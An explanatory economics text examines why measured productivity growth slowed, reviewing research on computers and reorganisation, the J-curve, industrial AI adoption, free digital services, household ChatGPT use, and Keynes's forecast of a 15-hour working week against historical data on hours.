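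Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which is the normal return that growth accounting assumes. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. They concluded that firms were also spending time and money on complementary investment, such as training and new procedures, which took years to produce results. On their interpretation, part of the high long-run return repays that investment and is not profit on the computers.

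Some of this pattern may have more mundane explanations. Records of a firm's computers contain errors, which obscure small changes more than large ones, and changes over one year are usually small. Successful firms may also buy more computers because they can afford to.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) provide more direct evidence on reorganisation in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They surveyed large American firms in the mid-1990s about their use of teams and how far ordinary employees decided the pace and methods of their own work. They matched the answers with data on each firm's computers, output and workforce. Firms with more computers tended to give employees more say and to have a more skilled workforce, and computers added more to output in firms that organised work this way.

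In a 1998 article on their early results, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off. The survey recorded work practices at only one point in time, so it cannot show that a firm became more productive after it reorganised. Good managers might have introduced both computers and decentralised work, and also raised productivity in other ways.

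Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, went further in separating management from technology. European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, but Europe did not share the American productivity revival after 1995. American firms may have been better at using computers, or the United States may have offered better conditions, such as larger markets or lighter regulation. Bloom and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by studying American-owned businesses in Europe, which operated under European conditions but often had American management practices.

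The American-owned establishments got more output from their IT than establishments owned by other multinationals. Their advantage was greatest in the industries that had led the revival in the United States. Comparing them with other multinationals is more informative than comparing them with local firms, because any multinational is likely to be large and experienced.

American companies might still have owned better sites or hired better workers, so Bloom and colleagues also examined takeovers. After an American multinational bought an establishment, the establishment's IT became more productive. Takeovers by multinationals from other countries did not have this effect. The building, the location and many of the staff would have stayed the same after a sale, so they cannot easily explain the change.

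Bloom and colleagues scored firms' management practices in a survey and tested whether the scores explained the American advantage. Most of the advantage was associated with stricter "people management", which covers how firms hire, reward, promote and dismiss employees. This is the best evidence that the return on computers depends on how a firm is run, but it isn't experimental. American buyers may have picked establishments that were ready to improve, and they may also have brought better software along with their management.

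All of these studies compare firms with one another, and a firm can gain at its rivals' expense. A retailer that uses computers to win customers from a competitor will look more productive and the competitor less so, while the industry gains little overall. This may be one reason firm-level studies found large benefits from computers, while Acemoglu and colleagues found no lasting advantage for the manufacturing industries that invested most in them.

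### The productivity J-curve

When a firm builds a new office, statisticians record the cost as investment. If its employees spend six months learning new software and redesigning procedures, statisticians usually record only their wages, even though the result may be useful for years, as a building is. Economists use the term "intangible capital" for lasting assets without physical form, such as know-how and business processes. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how omitting this capital distorts productivity figures when a general-purpose technology spreads.

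A hypothetical firm produces goods worth 1,000 a year, and its staff, machinery and prices never change. In the second year it diverts some employees from production to redesign the way they work, using effort that would have produced goods worth 50. Measured output falls to 950 while measured inputs stay the same, so statisticians record a 5% fall in TFP. But the firm has still produced output worth 1,000, made up of goods worth 950 and a new way of working that cost 50 to create.

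In the third year everyone returns to production. Suppose the new procedures add 10 a year to output, a 20% return on the 50 the firm invested. Measured output rises 6.3%, from 950 to 1,010, with no visible new input.

| Year | Measured output | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 95 | 100 |
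| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 1,010 | 101 | 100 |

True TFP stays at 100 in the third year because the extra 10 is the return on an asset that the firm paid for in the second year. Measured TFP first falls below true TFP and then rises above it, so its graph looks like a J.

A formula shows what determines the error. Let y be the growth rate of measured output, n the growth rate of uncounted investment and u the growth rate of the stock of intangible capital. Let s be uncounted investment as a share of true output, and β the share of income that intangible capital earns. If hours and ordinary capital are constant, measured TFP growth is simply y. True TFP growth is the growth of all output, (1 − s)y + sn, minus the contribution of intangible capital, βu. Subtracting true from measured growth gives

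error = βu − s(n − y)

The term s(n − y) lowers measured growth when uncounted investment grows faster than measured output, as it does when firms begin to adopt a new technology. The term βu raises measured growth as intangible capital accumulates and starts to add to output. When the second effect is larger than the first, official figures overstate productivity growth.

Uncounted investment can therefore hold measured growth down year after year only if it keeps rising as a share of output. If the firm in the example diverted 50 every year, its measured output would drop once and then rise slowly as the improvements added up. Reducing measured growth by one percentage point a year for ten years would require the share to rise by nearly ten percentage points, and by more if earlier investment was already raising output.

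Intangible capital rarely has a market price, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated it from share prices. If a firm has one dollar more of computers than a similar firm, and investors value it at several dollars more, the excess may reflect the know-how and procedures that go with the computers. After adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

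The estimate depends on investors being right about why computer-intensive firms are valuable. A high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or misplaced optimism, neither of which is a productive asset. The 15.9% is also a cumulative total up to 2017, so we can't infer from it how much of the slowdown after 2005 was measurement error.

### Factories that adopted AI

In the worked example the firm loses nothing in its second year, because the redesign is worth what it cost. Real reorganisations can also waste time and materials. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes losses at American manufacturers to this kind of disruption as well as to uncounted investment.

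McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Census Bureau, which surveyed factories about their use of AI in 2021. The survey covered uses such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision, in which software interprets camera images. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, they report that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI. The main obstacles were its cost and the difficulty of finding a use for it. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the results do not concern today's generative AI.

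McElheran and colleagues combined the survey answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. They estimated the early loss in three ways. The table shows the fall in productivity associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use.

| Comparison | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar size, industry, management and other technology, 2021 | 1.33% of TFP |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% |
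| Plants whose use of AI depended on having AI expertise, 2021 | about 44% of TFP |

The last estimate uses instrumental variables. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, so researchers who simply compare plants with and without it could mistake the effects of good management for those of the technology. The method avoids this by using a factor that affects adoption but has no other influence on productivity. McElheran and colleagues used whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. They then checked workshops that make one-off products, where AI has little to learn from, and found that expertise made no difference there to AI use or productivity, as the method requires.

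The 44% applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, which made up about 3% of the sample. These plants were much less likely than average to keep digital records, so they probably had poor data for an AI system to learn from. Losses of 1 or 2% are a better guide to the typical adopter. McElheran and colleagues described their results as causal evidence in the first version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but in the December 2025 version they no longer aimed for definitive causal estimates.

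Other records from the same plants suggest that production was disrupted. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. The larger inventories of unfinished goods point to disruption because American manufacturers had spent decades trying to reduce them.

Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. Many gave up management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor employees and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculated that abandoning these practices could explain about half of the productivity loss at older plants. Losses were smaller in factories that made a few products in a continuous flow, which gives AI a predictable process to learn from, and in firms trying to enter new markets.

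To find out which firms recovered, they took those already using AI in 2017 and followed them until 2021. On average, the early users that survived grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity than other manufacturers. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth over the period, but older firms benefited less.

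These figures leave out firms that closed, so they make adoption look safer than it was. They also do not show when an average adopter made up its losses, because the surveys did not record the year in which each firm began using AI. A 2% gain at younger plants is about the size of the typical early loss, so even some successful adopters may have done little more than break even by 2021.

### Whether the explanation can fail

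The J-curve is difficult to refute with national productivity figures because it fits both slow and fast growth. A defender can attribute slow growth to firms investing in reorganisation, and fast growth to the results of that investment. The revival of 1995 to 2004 could have come from reorganisation in the 1980s. The slow growth that followed could mean either that those gains had ended or that a new round of investment had begun. To make the J-curve testable, its defenders would have to specify in advance how much uncounted investment firms are making and how long it will take to raise productivity.

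The length of the delay is far from settled. In national figures, the productivity surge of the 1920s came about 40 years after the first factory motors, but Fiszbein and colleagues found gains and reorganisation within about ten years wherever electricity was cheap. The large firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied took five to seven years to get the most from their computers. With such a wide range, someone who chooses the delay after the fact can explain away almost any disappointing result.

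Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that gains take longer to appear across an economy than in a single firm, because firms do not all start at once. This makes the theory easier to test, since surveys can measure how many firms have started. If each firm needs about seven years and most had adopted a technology by a certain date, the gains should be visible within about a decade of that date.

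Another test is whether firms could plausibly have invested enough in redesign and training to explain the slowdown. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, reported that American manufacturing productivity grew 3.3% a year from 1987 to 2010 and then fell 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2023. If true productivity had kept growing at the old rate and uncounted investment explained the whole difference, measured output per hour in 2023 would have been only 63% of its true level. Manufacturers would have had to put an extra 37% of everything they produced into redesign and training, and still more if their earlier efforts had begun to raise output.

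That is not believable, particularly since more than three-quarters of plants used no AI in 2021. Uncounted investment may explain some of the manufacturing slowdown, but it cannot explain most of it. Gordon and Ryu blame a surge of imports that closed American factories and stopped manufacturing output from growing after 2000.

The theory does better with individual firms, where it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. McElheran and colleagues expected older plants to lose more than younger ones and inventories of unfinished goods to rise, and found both. The theory also predicts that the firms that spend the most on training and redesign will fall behind similar competitors at first and then overtake them. If they were still behind after about seven years, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the money had been wasted than to keep waiting.

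## Free online services and digital entertainment

Output statistics record what people buy, but many of the most widely used digital products are free. Some economists therefore argue that the productivity slowdown after 2004 is partly a measurement error, because the statistics omit the gains from search engines, digital maps and social networks. Cheap digital entertainment may also have reduced working hours by making free time more enjoyable.

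### Why a free map adds little to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. If a driver who would pay up to $50 for a road atlas buys one for $20, the purchase adds $20 to GDP. GDP has never included consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price, which is $30 in this case.

Suppose a woman buys a $20 atlas that is worth $50 to her, which gives her a consumer surplus of $30. If a free map on her phone is just as useful, she can stop buying atlases and spend the $20 on a meal. GDP stays the same, but she now has both the directions and the meal, and her consumer surplus from maps has risen to $50.

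Advertising pays for many free services, but GDP includes little of their value. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, explain that national accountants treat a service funded by advertising as an input to the advertisers' products, not as household consumption. Some economists have proposed counting it as consumption, but that would barely change GDP growth because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy. Greater use of an existing free service adds nothing to real GDP, which weights each quantity by its price, in this case zero.

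Byrne and colleagues also doubt that most of this value belongs in market output. When a family buys a football, GDP includes the ball but not the afternoon they spend playing with it. The family produces that recreation itself, using the ball and its own time. Watching online videos is similar, because viewers mainly contribute their own time. A better video site makes free time more enjoyable without helping any business produce more per hour of work.

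### What people would want to be paid

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. If half of users would give up a service for $100 and half would not, its median value is $100.

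Geography Realm's *How Much Would You Need to be Paid to Give Up Digital Maps?* reports that 2,885 people answered questions about eight kinds of service. The table shows the median amount people would need to be paid to give up each one for a year, as listed by Pulse Live.

| Service | Median payment for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
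| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

The researchers suggested that search, email and maps ranked highest because they have few substitutes. Someone who loses one music service can listen to the radio, but search engines have no obvious alternative.

The largest sums are hard to take literally. Those for search, email and maps total $29,592, about 70% of the average American's disposable income in 2015. People can ask for more compensation than they could afford to pay, and most of the answers had no consequences for the people giving them. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expresses doubt about the figure for search.

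Some participants had to give up Facebook to receive their money, which makes their answers more credible. The median payment was $40 to $50 for a month. That would be $480 to $600 a year, more than the $322 people wanted for giving up all social media, so the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

Adding up the values people place on individual services is also misleading. A person without search engines would rely more on maps and email, so the total could be less than the value she places on having all three. If one service is of little use without another, as online shopping might be without email, the total would be too high because it would count some of the same value twice.

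### How much output would have to be missing

A large consumer surplus does not by itself explain the slowdown, because people already had search engines and email in 2004. What matters is how much uncounted value has appeared since. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated how much would be needed. The formula is

missing output = Y × [(1 + d)^q − 1]

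In private businesses outside farming, labour productivity grew 0.711% a quarter from 1995 to 2004 and 0.330% a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. The difference of 0.381 percentage points compounds to 17.8% over the 43 quarters since the slowdown began. GDP was running at $18.06 trillion a year, so the output lost to the slowdown would be $3.21 trillion a year.

Those businesses produce only about three-quarters of GDP, and productivity may have slowed less elsewhere. Syverson therefore repeated the calculation using productivity for the whole economy, which had slowed by 0.324% a quarter. This gave $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. If mismeasurement explained the entire slowdown, the average American in 2015 would have received that much in uncounted benefits that did not exist in 2004.

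He compared this total with estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access. Most free services require an internet connection, so what people will pay for one should reflect much of the value of those services. Four studies of broadband, which he extended to 2015, implied a surplus of $17 billion to $132 billion a year.

By far the largest estimate came from Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow's method, which also values the time people spend online. Syverson added average disposable income of $42,100 to leisure time worth $86,300, a generous figure that prices every free hour at the average after-tax wage. He took 3% of the total, the top of Goolsbee and Klenow's range, which came to about $3,850 a person. He then counted only people with broadband and subtracted the benefit that already existed in 2004, which left $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

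The later choice experiments produced much larger numbers. If 200 million Americans each valued search at $17,530, the total would be $3.5 trillion a year, more than all the missing output. Defenders of the mismeasurement explanation would have to show both that these answers are realistic and that most of the value arose after 2004. The timing is difficult to show for search and email, but easier for digital maps and social media.

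Syverson also examined the industries that make computers, software and online services. Their inflation-adjusted output, after subtracting what they bought from other industries, rose from about $855 billion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have grown nearly fivefold instead of by 64%, and their output per worker would have risen 363%. These industries made up 7.7% of GDP in 2004, yet they would have had to supply uncounted output worth 15% of GDP by 2015.

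The slowdown in other countries does not fit the mismeasurement explanation either. Syverson found that the slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband. It was also unrelated to the size of a country's IT industry, apart from a weak pattern that depended entirely on Ireland.

If companies paid workers to make products and then gave them away, the wages would appear in national income even though the products would not appear in spending. US national income has exceeded measured output since 2004, by an average of 0.4% of GDP. But the gap opened in 1998, while productivity was growing quickly, and after 2004 the share of income going to profits rose while workers' share fell.

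### Mismeasurement before the slowdown

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argues that official figures have understated productivity growth for decades, perhaps by a lot. Byrne and colleagues agree that statisticians miss many improvements, but point out that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown after 2004 only if the error grew. If true growth had always been one percentage point above the official rate, both would have fallen by the same amount.

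Official statistics also contained serious errors in the earlier period. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80%. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, a panel that Congress asked to review the index, estimated that statisticians were missing improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5% a year.

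Byrne and colleagues recalculated growth using price indexes that better captured improvements in computers, communications equipment and software. They also added intangible investment that the official accounts omit. The table shows the annual percentage growth in output per hour in the business sector.

| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
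| Corrected figures | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown becomes larger. This is mainly because American factories came to make far fewer of the products that statisticians measure badly. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. If official figures understate the growth of this equipment by 10 percentage points a year, they understate total growth by 0.29 points at the earlier share and 0.05 points at the later one.

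Other corrections, for online shopping, faster internet connections, global trade and new methods of drilling for oil and gas, reduced the slowdown by about 0.2 points, not enough to offset the increase.

Byrne and colleagues also considered counting free services as market output. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh had estimated that the annual benefit from these services grew by about $25 billion a year between 2002 and 2011. Including these gains would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, about a sixth of the slowdown even if there had been none before 2004.

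These calculations make it very unlikely that free services explain most of the slowdown, although a small contribution is possible. The output lost to the slowdown has also grown over time. Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) quotes Syverson's estimate of $4 trillion a year, while the largest estimate he cited of the benefit from IT was about $900 billion.

### Cheap entertainment as a reason to work less

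Better entertainment can reduce working hours even if it has no effect on output per hour. Cheap, absorbing games make an evening off more enjoyable and less expensive, so some people may prefer more free time to more pay.

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst applied this idea to young American men, examining whether better video games and other recreational computing had drawn them away from paid work. The causation could also run the other way, since a man who loses his job has more time to play games.

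The model separates the effect of extra free time from the effect of better games by estimating how people use additional leisure. A leisure luxury is an activity that takes up a larger share of leisure time as total leisure grows. Suppose young men's past behaviour suggests that a 10% rise in their leisure would raise gaming time by 20%, which would make gaming a leisure luxury. If their leisure rises by 10% but gaming time rises by 50%, the extra leisure explains only part of the increase. The model attributes the rest to better games, on the assumption that technology did not change the appeal of eating, sleeping and personal care.

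A change in taste could produce the same pattern. If young men took up gaming because their friends had, the model's estimate of how much games had improved would be too high. The extra gaming could also replace television instead of work, so a large increase in playing time does not by itself imply a large fall in working hours.

Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel made a broader version of the argument in 2023, linking shorter working hours in many countries to the falling price of recreation. Cheaper recreation makes free time more attractive to everyone, not only to young men. But wages, taxes and labour laws changed over the same decades, and higher wages alone can shorten hours because people can afford to work less (the income effect). Estimates of the effect of recreation prices therefore depend on assumptions about how people responded to these other changes.

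### Generative AI at home

Generative AI could increase leisure more directly, by shortening the unpaid tasks people do online. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tested this with browsing records from American home computers between 2021 and 2024. Comscore, a media measurement company, collected the records from households that had agreed to be tracked. The main analysis covered 42,886 households.

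Blank and colleagues used a language model to sort about 160,000 websites by purpose. They counted search, shopping, education and job sites as productive, and social media, games and sports sites as leisure. They put YouTube and other sites with both uses in a mixed category. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, including 24.1% of younger households and 10.6% of older ones.

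Households that start using ChatGPT may be going through changes that also affect their browsing. A person who has lost a job, for example, might use it to write cover letters while spending more time on job sites. To avoid this problem, Blank and colleagues used households' 2021 browsing as an instrumental variable. They predicted adoption from the time each household had spent on sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely replace, then compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024.

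On this measure, households one standard deviation above average were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. Their leisure browsing rose by about 4% relative to other households, while their productive browsing did not change. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference, the change must have come from the few additional adopters. For them, adoption would have multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and total browsing by about 3.5, without changing time on productive sites.

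The estimate for leisure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from an increase of about 10% to a roughly 18-fold increase. It could also be too high if 2021 browsing affected later habits other than through ChatGPT use. For example, many of the sites ChatGPT could replace were educational, and students who used them in 2021 may have finished school by 2024. However, Blank and colleagues found no difference in browsing trends during the year before ChatGPT's release.

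In the half-hour periods when people visited ChatGPT, they spent 80.1% of their browsing time on productive sites and 7.6% on leisure sites, which suggests they were not using it mainly for fun. After they adopted it, the share of their browsing spent on search engines and news fell, while the share spent on games rose. Blank and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had made household tasks more efficient and that people had used the time saved for leisure.

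They did not observe how quickly anyone finished a task, so they inferred the time saved from a model adapted from the one Aguiar and colleagues used. When households spend more time online for other reasons, such as rain, productive browsing usually rises too, though less than leisure browsing. After adoption, leisure browsing rose without the large increase in productive browsing that would normally accompany it. Under the model, this implies that people were getting more done in the same time.

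Blank and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%, but other assumptions they considered gave figures as low as 1%. They calculated the headline range by multiplying the logarithm of the underlying efficiency gain by a number below one, about 0.16 in the middle of their preferred settings. Reversing that step implies that people completed their online tasks at least 30 times as fast, which is not believable as an average. The estimate may therefore include changes in browsing that ChatGPT did not cause.

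The source of the extra leisure time is also unclear. The November 2025 draft by Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) reported that adopting ChatGPT reduced households' productive activities, but the 2026 version found no change in the time spent on them. If that time did not fall, ChatGPT did not free any of it for games or social media. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, Schubert said that time online had become more attractive overall. The additional hours must then have come from something the data do not cover, such as phones, television, sleep or paid work. A household that switched from television to streaming films on a laptop would show the same increase in leisure browsing without having any more leisure.

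## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the record of working hours

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast that within a century people in rich countries might work only 15 hours a week. American output per hour has since grown about as fast as he expected. The full-time working week fell from 47 hours to just under 39 by 1970, then stayed almost the same for the next four decades.

### The 1930 essay

Keynes made the forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), when many people in Britain believed that the rapid progress of the nineteenth century was over. He thought they had mistaken the pains of rapid change for decline. Technical efficiency in Europe was improving by more than 1% a year, and American factory output per head had risen 40% between 1919 and 1925. If the world's capital grew 2% a year, it would reach about seven and a half times its size in a century. He predicted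 that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high after a century, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

To address the possibility that people would keep wanting more, Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us superior to others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and then turn their energies to "non-economic purposes". This forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

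The 15-hour week comes from Keynes's discussion of what he called technological unemployment, which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his readers' lifetimes. He regarded the resulting unemployment as a temporary problem of adjustment and believed that, in the long run, it meant humanity was solving the problem of scarcity.

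Keynes worried more about what people would do with their freedom. After generations of toil, he thought, most people would need some work to be content. They would "spread the bread thin on the butter" by sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. The figure was his guess at how much work would satisfy people, and he did not derive it from wages or prices.

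Keynes did not say whether an eightfold rise in living standards meant eight times the output per hour or eight times the income, which differ greatly if hours fall. If output per hour rises eightfold and the working week falls from 47 hours to 15, weekly income becomes 8 × 15/47, or about 2.5 times its old level. For income to rise eightfold on a 15-hour week, output per hour would have to rise 25-fold, which requires growth of 3.3% a year for a century.

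### Hours at work since 1870

*The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) compiles working hours for 14 countries from 1870 to 2000. The table gives its estimates of annual hours per worker for the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Year | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,096 | 2,755 |
| 1913 | 2,900 | 2,656 |
| 1929 | 2,316 | 2,257 |
| 1950 | 2,008 | 2,112 |
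| 1973 | 1,942 | 1,919 |
| 2000 | 1,878 | 1,653 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers, while those from 1950 are averages for everyone with a job, including part-timers. Part of the fall after 1929 therefore reflects the change of definition. Annual hours in 2000 were still far above 780, the total for a 15-hour week.

Keynes was writing just after working hours had fallen unusually fast. The British working year hardly changed between 1870 and 1913, but then shortened by about 1% a year until 1929. If it had kept shrinking at that rate for another century, it would have reached about 816 hours, or just under 16 hours a week. Keynes did not make this calculation, but it makes his forecast look less fanciful. The American working year was shortening even faster, by 1.4% a year.

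Huberman and Minns regard the interwar period as exceptional. After the First World War, political and social pressure shortened the working day in many countries at once, and in 1919 the new International Labour Organization urged governments to adopt a standard eight-hour day. Such a change is hard to repeat every decade. By 1940 Americans typically worked eight hours a day, five days a week. Later reductions came largely through holidays, leave and earlier retirement, according to Our World in Data.

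Productivity has followed Keynes's forecast much more closely than working hours have. Ramey and Francis (2009) calculated that American output per hour in 2005 was 5.6 times its 1930 level. Even at 1.4% annual growth, the slow pace of 2005 to 2018, it would reach about 7.9 times the 1930 level by 2030, close to the top of Keynes's range.

### School, retirement and women's work

The average American worker worked 53 hours a week in 1900 and fewer than 38 in 2005, but the population as a whole did not gain 15 hours of leisure. Ramey and Francis estimated how all Americans aged 14 and over, employed or not, spent their time. The table shows average weekly hours. Commuting and a fixed 77 hours for sleep, meals and personal care make up the rest of the week.

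| | 1900 | 1930 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 27.7 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| School and homework | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Household work | 22.8 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

Between 1930 and 2005 leisure rose by about an hour a week, or 3%, while output per hour rose 460%. Most of the leisure that Americans had gained by 1980 disappeared over the next 25 years.

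Paid work per person fell much less than paid work per worker because far more women took jobs. Among people aged 25 to 54, men's average paid work fell from 49 hours a week in 1900 to 37 in 2005, while women's rose from 8 hours to 26. The average for both sexes together rose slightly, from 29.6 hours to 31.3, and the age group's leisure time was almost exactly the same in 2005 as in 1900.

Teenagers aged 14 to 17 did 18 fewer hours of paid work a week than in 1900 and spent 18 more hours on school, averaged over the whole year. School may be more pleasant than factory work, but few teenagers would consider it leisure.

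People aged 65 and over gained much more leisure than anyone else, about 14 hours a week since 1900, mainly because most of them stopped working. An American born in 2000 who reaches 14 can also expect 48% more hours of leisure over the rest of their life than one born in 1890. Almost all of this increase comes from living longer, since leisure's share of a lifetime rose only from 24% to 26%.

Household appliances saved less time than one might expect. Between 1900 and 1960, as electricity, washing machines and refrigerators spread through American homes, average household work per person rose from 22.8 hours a week to 24.9. Women aged 25 to 54 cut theirs from 50 hours to 42, but men of the same age increased theirs from 4 to 11. Women's household work fell faster after 1965, when many more of them were taking jobs, so appliances alone cannot explain that decline. Ramey and Francis note that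 appliances made housework much less physically demanding without necessarily making it shorter.

One possible reason is that machines replaced hired help as well as the family's own work. Maids, laundresses and other domestic servants made up 8% of the American workforce in 1870 and less than 1% by the early twenty-first century. A family that bought a washing machine and stopped paying a laundress might have spent more of its own time on laundry.

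The estimates for the early twentieth century are rough. When Ramey and Francis combined several extreme assumptions about how much household work people did, their estimate of leisure in 1900 fell by three hours, which would nearly double the gain over the century. Even the larger gain would be small compared with the growth of productivity.

### Why estimates of leisure disagree

Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found much larger gains over a shorter period. They used time diaries, in which people record what they did over one day. They reported that between 1965 and 2003, leisure rose by 6 to 9 hours a week for American men and by 4 to 8 hours for women. Men gained time by doing less paid work. In a 2006 draft, Aguiar and Hurst estimated that women had cut household work by about 11 hours a week and added about 5 hours of paid work.

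The two pairs of economists disagree partly because they define leisure differently. Ramey and Francis relied on a 1985 survey in which Americans rated how much they enjoyed activities on a scale from 0 to 10. Paid work scored 7.0, and they generally did not count anything less enjoyable as leisure. Playing with children (8.8) and gardening (7.1) counted, but routine child care (6.4) and yard work (5.0) did not. Aguiar and Hurst included more child care in leisure, which increased the gain in leisure they found.

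Some of the difference comes from the surveys. Aguiar and Hurst counted meals at the workplace as work in the early diaries, which made the later fall in working time look larger. Ramey and Francis left those meals out and took paid hours from official labour surveys. Ramey's reply to Aguiar and Hurst, *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (2007), corrected what she considered inconsistent categories and removed some unenjoyable activities from leisure. This reduced the estimated gain in leisure to 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women.

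Estimates of leisure also depend on whom they cover. Aguiar and Hurst studied adults and adjusted for changes in the population's makeup, such as its age. An early draft of *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis 2006) averaged over everyone, including young children, and found that leisure per person was about the same as in 1900. Children have more free time than adults, and their share of the population has fallen, which lowers the average even if people of every age gain some leisure.

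Aguiar and Hurst's adjustment for age is appropriate for comparing a typical adult's free time with that of a similar adult in 1965. Today's adult probably has a few more hours a week. But even the highest estimate of the gain is less than a third of the 32 hours a full-time worker would gain by going from 47 hours of work a week to 15.

Keynes feared that ordinary people would struggle to fill their leisure. John Robinson, who directed a long-running study of how people in the United States use their time, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that for every extra hour of free time Americans had gained since 1965, they had watched an extra hour of television.

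### How strongly hours respond to pay

Keynes expected that higher pay would lead people to work much less. In the terms introduced earlier, he assumed that the income effect would be far stronger than the substitution effect. Economists can express the balance between them as an hours elasticity, the percentage by which hours fall in the long run when real wages rise 1%. If the elasticity is ν, then

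new hours = old hours × (new wage / old wage)^(−ν)

In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) built a model in which this elasticity stays constant as an economy grows. Standard growth models set it at zero, which keeps hours constant. They objected that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across many countries for more than a century, and worked out which preferences between goods and free time would produce a steady fall in hours while wages and spending grew steadily.

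One example from the family of preferences they identified shows how it works. Suppose a person's enjoyment of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−1.5), where c is total spending, and the burden of an extra hour of work is ψh, where h is hours worked and ψ is a constant. At an hourly wage w, the person keeps adding hours until the enjoyment from another hour's pay just equals the burden of earning it:

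w × c^(−1.5) = ψ × h

If people spend what they earn, c = wh. Substituting this into the equation gives h^2.5 = w^(−0.5)/ψ, so hours are proportional to w^(−0.2), an elasticity of 0.2 in magnitude. Hours fall as wages rise because the exponent on spending is below −1. If it were −1, doubling a person's spending would halve the value of an extra dollar, which would exactly offset a doubled wage and leave hours unchanged. With an exponent of −1.5, the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half, so people take part of the gain as free time.

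Boppart and Krusell based their value for the elasticity on rough long-run averages. Output per hour has grown about 2% a year and hours have fallen about 0.4% a year, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2. The table shows what a 47-hour week would become at this and other values if hourly pay rose eightfold.

| Hours elasticity | Working week | Weekly income (1930 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 hours | 8.0 |
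| 0.1 | 38 hours | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 31 hours | 5.3 |
| 0.55 | 15 hours | 2.5 |

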